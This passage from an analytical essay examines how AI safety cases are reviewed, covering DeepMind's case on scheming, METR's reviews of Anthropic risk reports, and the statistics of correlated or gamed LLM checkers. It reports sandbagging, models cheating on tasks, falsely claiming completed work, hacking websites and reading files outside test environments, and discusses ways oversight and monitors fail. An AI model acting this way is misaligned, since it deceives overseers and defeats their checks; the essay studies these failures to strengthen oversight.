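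They also argue that no practical amount of testing from the outside would be enough, because systems that can cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. With $n$ independent tests and no failures, 95% confidence in a failure rate below $p$ requires:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$, that is about three billion tests. One in a billion may not be the right target for an AI model used inside a company, and DeepMind set no numerical target. But even a target of one in a million would take three million tests that resembled real use.

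### DeepMind's own account of the limits

Phuong and colleagues had already disclosed many of the weaknesses. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and noted that DeepMind had identified 10 of them. These 10 include the possibilities that an AI acts too fast for human oversight, that companies oversee AI less strictly to save money, that the tests are too specific, and that the model deliberately underperforms. DeepMind also acknowledged that its human baselines were few and noisy and called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

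DeepMind said these doubts are important but that the case should still hold in the near future. It limited the case to the tested models and their immediate successors within four months. That is a reasonable precaution with fast-changing models, although the reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when the case expires. They noted that a developer is probably improving the same capabilities the case assumes are missing, since planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

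The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The information sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Open doubts and rough thresholds are much easier to excuse if the case was a research paper.

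Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing the tests, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field. Most other public justifications for deploying a frontier model are less explicit, so reviewers would have had less to criticise in them.

### Which findings software could make

Nobody appears to have run a checker on the DeepMind case, so the following table is an analysis of which method could plausibly produce each finding, not a result of the review.

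| Finding | Plausible method | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without side-claims, and evidence without an argument | Graph check | A rule that requires both |
| Open defeaters | Graph check | A recorded status for each defeater |
| "Model X" and "deployment Y" never filled in | Graph check with a text search | A list of placeholders |
| Top claim broader than the argument about scheming | Logic check | Separate symbols for the two kinds of harm |
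| Undefined terms, and wording that differs between text and diagram | Language model | The full paper |
| No threat modelling behind the claim about human oversight | Language model | The full paper |
| No expert consensus in the cited works | Language model | The cited works |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests alike | Language model | Descriptions of the tests |
| Severe accidents under ordinary oversight | Outside knowledge | A history of accidents |
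| Missing capabilities supplied by prompts, memory or tools | Outside knowledge | A model of the deployed system |
| Oversight weaker than the case assumes | Outside knowledge | The company's procedures and records |

Of the ten defeaters that DeepMind had not already noted, five come mainly from reading the paper closely or comparing it with its sources: the broad top claim, the missing consensus, the missing evidence about oversight, the arbitrary threshold and the narrow awareness tests. The other five depend on knowing how a deployed model could cause harm with only one of the two capabilities, or with help from its environment. Some defeaters could fit in either group. For example, any reader can see from the descriptions that the awareness tests are alike, but only someone who knows about real deployments can say what the tests leave out.

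A language model could supply some of the outside knowledge. It has probably read about CrowdStrike and could suggest it as a counter-example, but it would also suggest many others, and an expert would still have to judge which of them affect the argument. A model could not learn the company's own procedures, such as how closely Google reviews AI-written code, from any amount of public text.

The sorting was done in hindsight, and it is easier to say that a language model could find a missing threat model once somebody has reported it missing. The language model would also have to open the sources. None of the findings in the table is an internal contradiction in the strict sense. The problems were claims that were vague, too broad or poorly supported, so a program that only looked for contradictions would have reported no problems with the case.

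Automatic checks might have helped the reviewers as well. Their list of defeaters skips two numbers, which a program could detect. In one appendix, they write that DeepMind requires "top-human level" situational awareness, although the case requires only a basic level. A solver could also have compared Knight Capital's loss with the billion-dollar definition of severe harm. None of these slips undermines the main findings, but they show that expert reviews can contain the same kinds of defect as the cases they examine.

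### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more help from the developer. The inconsistencies it found were often between a report and some other record.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the main problem was a claim that Anthropic used outside its scope. Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It then relied on this to argue that the model was not concealing bad motives during tests. METR objected that keeping quiet about a motive, or recognising a test, might be simple. In symbols, the claim was:

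$$\forall t\,(\mathrm{Complex}(t) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Hide}(t))$$

This rules out hiding a motive only if hiding a motive is a complex task. A solver would show that the argument lacked this premise, and METR pointed out that the premise might be false.

METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts from it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR requested details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Comparing sentences would not have revealed this, because no document yet contained the relevant facts.

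METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. But according to the document Anthropic published with the model, three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the summary somewhat overstated the result, since the follow-up might have pressured the five staff. A language model given both documents could plausibly have detected the difference, but not whether anyone felt pressured.

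Other objections in the same review concern claims that fit together poorly but don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic argued that its training gave the model no significant incentive to develop dangerous, coherent goals, which METR found "somewhat in tension" with observed misbehaviour. For example, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although the counts used different methods. A model can cheat without having a coherent plan, so a rule that treated the two statements as contradictory would be too strict.

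METR also noticed that Anthropic's 2026 report left an assumption out of its list of essential claims. The 2025 report had relied on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report's argument about sabotage at other developers still seemed to depend on that assumption. A program could have found the omission by comparing the two reports' lists. Anthropic revised the report after METR's comments, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

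METR found a simpler error in Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. A program could have caught this by counting the raw responses. Despite its criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because later tests and public use had given no sign that the model could automate research in any key field.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim in its case on misalignment. The DeepMind case lacked a side-claim of this sort.

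The same report contains a discrepancy that public readers could not have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two versions are logically compatible, but the public one sounds more certain.

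METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data.

Access has varied a lot between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they reviewed the August section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact their text, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. METR can therefore compare claims with internal records, but the public cannot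 always repeat the comparison. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

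## Oversight risks when AI checks the argument

A developer can have one language model write a safety case, have another check it, and show a person only the result. A single checker's miss rate and false alarm rate don't measure every way this process can fail. The two models may miss the same flaw. The writing model may revise the argument until the checker stops flagging problems. The person who signs off the case may review it less carefully, and the case may be wrong as a whole even though every part passes.

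### Models that miss the same flaw

In the earlier example, 30% of cases contained a serious contradiction, and the checker caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones. After one clean report, the probability of a contradiction was still 14%. A second clean report lowers that probability only if the second checker makes different mistakes.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two checkers' verdicts, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same), both among contradictory cases and among sound ones. With a miss rate $m$ of 0.3 and a false alarm rate $f$ of 0.2, the chances that both reports are clean are:

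$$P(\text{both clean} \mid \text{contradiction}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

$$P(\text{both clean} \mid \text{sound}) = (1-f)^2 + \rho\,f(1-f)$$

For independent checkers, these come to 0.09 and 0.64, so the probability of a contradiction after two clean reports is:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.09}{0.3 \times 0.09 + 0.7 \times 0.64} \approx 0.06$$

| Correlation between the checkers | Probability of a contradiction after two clean reports |
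|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 12% |
| 1 | 14% |

The difference grows with the number of checkers. The chance that a contradiction remains would be about 1 in 42,000 after ten independent clean reports, but still 14% after ten identical ones.

Checking an argument again with the same model seems to add very little. In Bąba and Chudziak's experiment on small argument graphs, Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times. Where the researchers had deleted a field, it missed the defect in all three runs for about 4% of the graphs and in one or two runs for another 3%, so its miss rate per run was 5% or 6%. If the runs had been independent, all three would have missed the defect in fewer than one graph in 4,000, but they did so in about one in 25. The 4% is only four or five graphs, so this is a rough measure, but the misses were clearly concentrated in the same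 graphs.

There is less evidence about using different models. When Bloomfield compared the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had written for the HARDENS reactor protection system, both lists covered similar core risks, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Only Gemini's list included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included the risk that the tools might create false confidence. Using a second model was therefore useful, but neither list contained the specific defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although the models found the general type.

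In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give several reasons to expect correlated errors. Copies of one model share weights (the numbers it learns in training). Different models may share training data and methods, and those trained to satisfy the same scoring system will inherit its biases. The paper does not measure how large the effect is.

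*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* provides indirect evidence. Its classifier distinguished assurance cases written by GPT-4o from those written by people with an F-score of about 0.94, so GPT-4o's cases must have shared recognisable patterns. However, the data included only seven human-written cases in GSN, and GPT-4o had also supplied the links between the boxes in its own cases. The shared patterns also do not establish shared blind spots.

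Self-preference is easier to measure. Anthropic asks its Claude models to grade transcripts and tests whether the grades rise when it tells them that Claude wrote the transcripts. According to hugobowne's summary, in *Section 4b*, of the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed a larger bias. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told that Claude was the author.

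This bias is small, and a developer can reduce it by hiding the author's name, although Bowkis and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues. But the test changes only the label on the transcript, so a model could show no bias on it and still miss every flaw that another Claude model would miss.

Using models from several companies should help more. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the models evaluating Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic used two Claude models to run its main behavioural audit, but its system card also reports a smaller audit by Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute. In that audit, three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored every transcript, and Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly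 accessible model on nearly all the measures. The smaller audit answers part of the objection, but the card reports the average of the three scores, and the disagreements between the judges would reveal more about shared errors.

### Revising until the checker is silent

The clean-report calculation assumes that the author submits a case once. If the author revises it until the checker raises no more objections, every case ends up with a clean report. The report's value then depends on how the author eliminated the objections.

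Suppose each contradictory case has one contradiction, and let $r$ be the share of the reported contradictions that the author really repairs. The author only rewords the others until the checker stops noticing them. With the same figures as before, the share of finished cases that contain a contradiction is:

$$0.3 \times \big(0.3 + 0.7(1-r)\big) = 0.30 - 0.21\,r$$

If the author repairs every reported contradiction, 9% of the finished cases still contain one, compared with 14% of cases that get a clean report the first time. The figure rises to about 20% if the author repairs half of the reported contradictions. If the author repairs none, it is still 30%, even though all the cases look clean. The author has to repair about 77% of the reported contradictions for a clean report after revision to be as reassuring as a clean first report.

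Rewording a claim can hide a contradiction unintentionally. In the battery case, G2 is the claim that short circuits cannot occur, and G5 is the claim that they do. An engineer might change G2 to "the design prevents short circuits" because it reads better. A solver without a rule connecting "prevents" to "never occurs" would then report no contradiction, although the design is the same. A language model can produce hundreds of such revisions in an afternoon, so it is more likely than a person to accidentally find wording that passes the check.

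Bowkis and colleagues describe the same effect when people do the checking. Training on human feedback rewards a model for work that people approve. Where people are poor judges of the work, the remaining errors are mostly ones they don't notice.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows both the problem and a partial remedy. (This is a different Chen from the developer of Trusta.) In the experiment, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten failures in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden score. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

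The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero unless a method improves every benchmark, so the agents couldn't make up for failing one test by doing very well on another. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which an agent cheated. Even without cheating, the best result is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

For a safety case, the equivalent would be drafting with several different checkers and keeping another for the final review, without showing the author its reports. The comparison is imperfect because a benchmark measures a model's behavior, while a checker evaluates an author's writing. If the author revises the case in response to the hidden checker's report, the next review needs a different checker.

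In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar objection to Anthropic's August report, which lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. He thinks dealing with eight known dangers is weak evidence that the company can deal with unexpected ones, unless it prepared its defences without those eight in mind.

### When the reviewer becomes a supervisor

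Graydon and Lehman distinguish between reviewing a case, which means asking whether the argument is sound, and supervising a checker, which means judging whether its report is right and what it might have left out. They focus on the performance of the complete system, including the people in it, so it is not enough to say that people make mistakes and that automation must help. They list 14 questions for researchers to answer, including whether a tool makes readers more or less likely to notice evidence against a claim.

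Graydon and Lehman worry mainly that a tool cannot do the thinking, which is the hard part of assurance. A tool could make it harder to think properly and more tempting to skip the effort. Bloomfield makes a similar point about the people who write safety cases. British nuclear regulation treats a safety case partly as a way for an operator to show that it understands its plant. On that view, people produce good cases because they struggle with them, and a program that spares them the struggle may leave them with less understanding.

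Bloomfield noticed some of these effects when he generated defeaters with ChatGPT and Gemini. The exercise helped him clarify what he was asking and revealed different assumptions about scope. But he found it "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace real thinking and that a long list of defeaters can obscure the important doubts. This is one expert's impression rather than a measurement, but he had worked on assurance cases for decades and was watching for the problem.

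Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and check it less carefully themselves. Nobody appears to have measured it among reviewers of assurance cases. Bowkis and colleagues, citing a 2012 paper by Goddard and colleagues, warn that reviewers under pressure to get through a lot of AI-generated research will probably catch fewer mistakes.

Some arithmetic shows when the effect would matter most. Suppose an unaided reviewer catches 60% of contradictions. If the checker catches a share $c$, and the reviewer then catches a share $h$ of the ones it missed, together they catch:

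$$c + (1-c)\,h$$

| Checker alone catches | Reviewer stays as careful ($h$ = 60%) | Reviewer is half as careful ($h$ = 30%) | Reviewer stops looking ($h$ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 79% | 70% |
| 26% | 70% | 48% | 26% |

With the better checker, the pair catches more than the 60% that the reviewer catches alone, even if the reviewer stops looking. With the weaker one, the reviewer has to catch at least 46% of the contradictions the checker misses for the pair to do as well as the reviewer alone. The two checkers' rates in the table are roughly those of Teo and colleagues' system on inserted contradictions and on real errors. A company that tested its checker only on inserted contradictions might wrongly think its reviewers could safely relax.

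An experiment could measure automation bias directly by giving some reviewers a fake checker that always reports no contradictions. If they found fewer contradictions than unaided reviewers did in the same time, the difference would be due to this bias. The researchers would have to tell the participants afterwards that the checker was fake, and not use the results in any real decision.

Anthropic's investigation of its contractor chats shows how human oversight can leave an AI checker's misses uncounted. The Next Web reports that about 133 million exchanges ran without the company's bioweapon filters. Claude Sonnet 5 screened what the users had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning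 misuse.

Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help only a little. If staff read 3,000 and found no misses, the true rate of misses among unflagged transcripts could still be one in 1,000, which would be 133,000 exchanges. Anthropic could learn more about misses by adding known harmful conversations to the data and counting how many the model flags.

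### A consistent case can be wrong as a whole

A checker can confirm that a case is consistent and that every claim has support even if the case omits the most important danger. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not treat the platforms on which contractors chat with its models as a source of risk, although the filters were off there at the time. In August, the company revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. A checker could not have found the gap by comparing the claims in the February report, because none of them covered these platforms.

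A case can also depend heavily on one claim. The first claim in the August report's section on misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning that leaves no trace in their written thoughts. Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's admission that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. He also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, because it took a large retrospective review to discover three incidents in which models had hacked real websites during tests. A program could map the links between the claims, but somebody would have to know about those incidents to question whether monitoring works.

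Bowkis and colleagues turn this kind of worry into a general argument about using AI to do safety research. They imagine a developer whose current AI agents help to study the next generation. The result is an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the new agents go to work and help to assess their own successors. A safety case is one form of such an assessment. To isolate the problem, Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Their argument then has five steps:

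1. Assessing safety requires judgements that have no clear test of success and that people systematically get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
2. Agents learn to make these judgements from human feedback, so their work contains errors that human reviewers don't notice.
3. Even if every piece of research is correct, the overall assessment can be wrong because somebody misjudged how the pieces depend on each other.
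4. Trial and error is not a safe way to discover the mistake, because the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds it.
5. Agents therefore have to be reliable at these tasks from the start, and the two main approaches to training them have unsolved problems.

One such judgement is how much evidence a test result provides about a model's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues support the claim that people judge such questions badly with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected them, but safety researchers can't simply deploy a powerful AI system and see whether it causes a disaster.

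Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes a person would never think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file the tested model can read. They can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, they may use arguments that no person can follow.

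The third step matters even if reviewers catch every individual error. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each test for this. If the agent is not scheming, each paper is sure to find nothing wrong, and if it is scheming, each has a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong. If the papers are independent and all ten find nothing, the probability of scheming falls to about one in 138,000:

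$$\frac{0.3 \times (1/3)^{10}}{0.3 \times (1/3)^{10} + 0.7} \approx 0.000007$$

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would find nothing wrong whatever the agent was like. The probability of scheming is then about 4%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times \left(0.9 \times (1/3)^{10} + 0.1\right)}{0.3 \times \left(0.9 \times (1/3)^{10} + 0.1\right) + 0.7} \approx 0.04$$

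A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not reduce this. The figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in words. They add that the papers in a group can be jointly dependent even when every pair is independent, much as three claims can conflict even when every pair is consistent. Asking an agent to select the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgement.

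Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for such work. The first is to train them on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design good new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody can check whether the skill has carried over without a way to grade the harder task.

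The second approach, scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue until a person has to settle only one disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this may help, but they worry that some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. They also see a problem with combining the answers. In a deductive argument, the person only needs to know that every step holds, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and existing methods don't handle this.

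Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian belief networks, which map how uncertainties depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby have also proposed them for safety cases. These networks offer some help, but somebody has to list the uncertainties first, and a network would not reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how common undetected errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed, in 29% of attempts, to have completed an impossible coding task. Those errors were detected, so they are weak evidence of how many go undetected. The historical examples show that experts can be wrong for decades, but not that AI-assisted reviewers would do worse than experts alone.

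Chen and colleagues' work on training methods offers a partial reply. Their best automated methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. The comparison favours the agents because they could test a method and use the score to improve it, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. More importantly, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they agree that automated research may be dangerous where human judgement is the only test. Checking whether a model has exceeded a reported threshold is closer to their experiment, while deciding whether a whole safety case is convincing is closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

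### Models that review their developer's assessments

Anthropic has repeatedly asked a Claude model to review the company's safety assessment before publication. The model gets a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions so it can judge whether the draft misrepresents or leaves out anything important.

The table summarises four of these reviews from 2026. It covers the August risk report and system cards for three releases, including the one Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

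| Assessment | Reviewing model | Main objections | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | No test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves in training so as to earn a good grade | Agreed that it would ideally have better measurements |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | The draft did not fully reflect two known problems, and one passage was gentler than the internal version | Stated that it had reviewed the observations |
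| Risk report (August) | Mythos 5 | One section was too reassuring, a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and the public version redacted an important incident in full | Called the criticisms fair, and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | The draft covered two worrying incidents only in aggregate and left known gaps out of its list of blind spots | Broadly agreed, but said it needed other organisations' approval to describe the incidents |

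These reviews found gaps between what the company knew and what it planned to publish. The objection about data in the August report is especially relevant to optimisation because some of Anthropic's tests had leaked into the training data, so a good score on those tests may partly reflect training on them. An outside reader could not have learned this from the published results. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the company's estimate of the risk.

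However, all four reviews endorsed the assessment overall, and nobody has published a miss rate for this kind of reviewer. A long list of small criticisms followed by a favourable verdict may make a document seem more thoroughly checked than it is. Anthropic could test the reviewer by removing a few known incidents from a draft and counting how many of the omissions it flags. The August review took 24 minutes, so repeating it several times would not take long.

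The reviewer is also not very independent. Mythos 5's August review began with a statement that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. While preparing the review for Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview would look up its review of the previous model and produce a very similar one. Anthropic now tells the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews, which removes one source of correlation, but the reviewer is still made by the company whose work it judges.

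Mythos Preview's review of the Sonnet 5 assessment was revised before publication. Mythos Preview initially objected that the draft assessment omitted two declines in how well Sonnet 5 followed guidelines for messages to suicidal users, and called for more discussion of leaks of confidential information. A person then briefly discussed the section's intended scope with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has usually treated the suicide guidelines as outside that scope, and Mythos Preview concluded after further investigation that leaks had not become more common overall.

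Both changes may well have been right, but a reviewer that withdraws objections after talking to the author provides weaker evidence than one that never had them, and readers need to know which happened. Anthropic disclosed the original concerns in a caption. When METR revised its review of the February risk report, it went further and published both the original and the updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

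More fundamentally, a model that compares a draft with internal discussions can find only what someone in the company has already noticed. In its September system card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and a milder case in which a model read files outside its test environment. Checking a draft against the company's internal messages could not have revealed these incidents before the outside evaluators reported them.

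### Replies and safeguards

Human reviewers miss flaws too, as they did in Greenwell and colleagues' study and in the Nimrod safety case. A fair test of these risks therefore compares people who use a checker with people who don't, rather than a checker with a perfect reviewer.

The disagreement between Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers also suggests that human reviewers may make less correlated errors than repeated runs of one model, so their separate opinions are valuable. A reviewer should therefore read the case and write down their doubts before seeing the checker's report, much as the DeepMind reviewers did before comparing notes. This takes longer, but a clean report is then less likely to influence the first reading.

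Some risks are smaller if the checker may only raise doubts and never approve a case because, as Viger argued, false doubt does less harm than false confidence. A rule that a clean report must not count as evidence for the case would also prevent a developer from using one to justify a shorter review. The rule is hard to follow, because a manager who sees no objections after 50 runs will probably feel reassured whatever the procedure says. The rule also discards useful evidence, since a clean report from a good, independent checker lowers the probability of a contradiction.

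It is better to rely on machines for proofs and exact citations, because people can verify the result without trusting the model that produced it. A small proof-checking program can test every step of a formal proof, and a text search can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the cited document. Neither test depends on how persuasive the author is, and revising the argument until it passes does no harm if the reader needs only what the test checks. But a proof may start from a false premise or a mistranslated claim, and a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion. For example, the argument in DeepMind's safety case was valid, but the reviewers disputed its premises.

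For everything else, outsiders with access to internal records are probably the strongest safeguard. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the February report, which relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on such evidence. Anthropic also published its 2025 pilot report together with METR's review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the whole August report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not and recommends that it do so next time.

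Outsiders can also share assumptions with the developer, and they may use the same models to help them read. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose testing whole review processes. In one experiment, non-experts would use AI to judge work that is hard for them but easy for specialists. Comparing their judgments with the specialists' answers would show whether the AI had helped. In another, one team would put errors into a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of AI agents. Some errors could be detectable only by combining several papers, which would test how well the process handles interdependent evidence.
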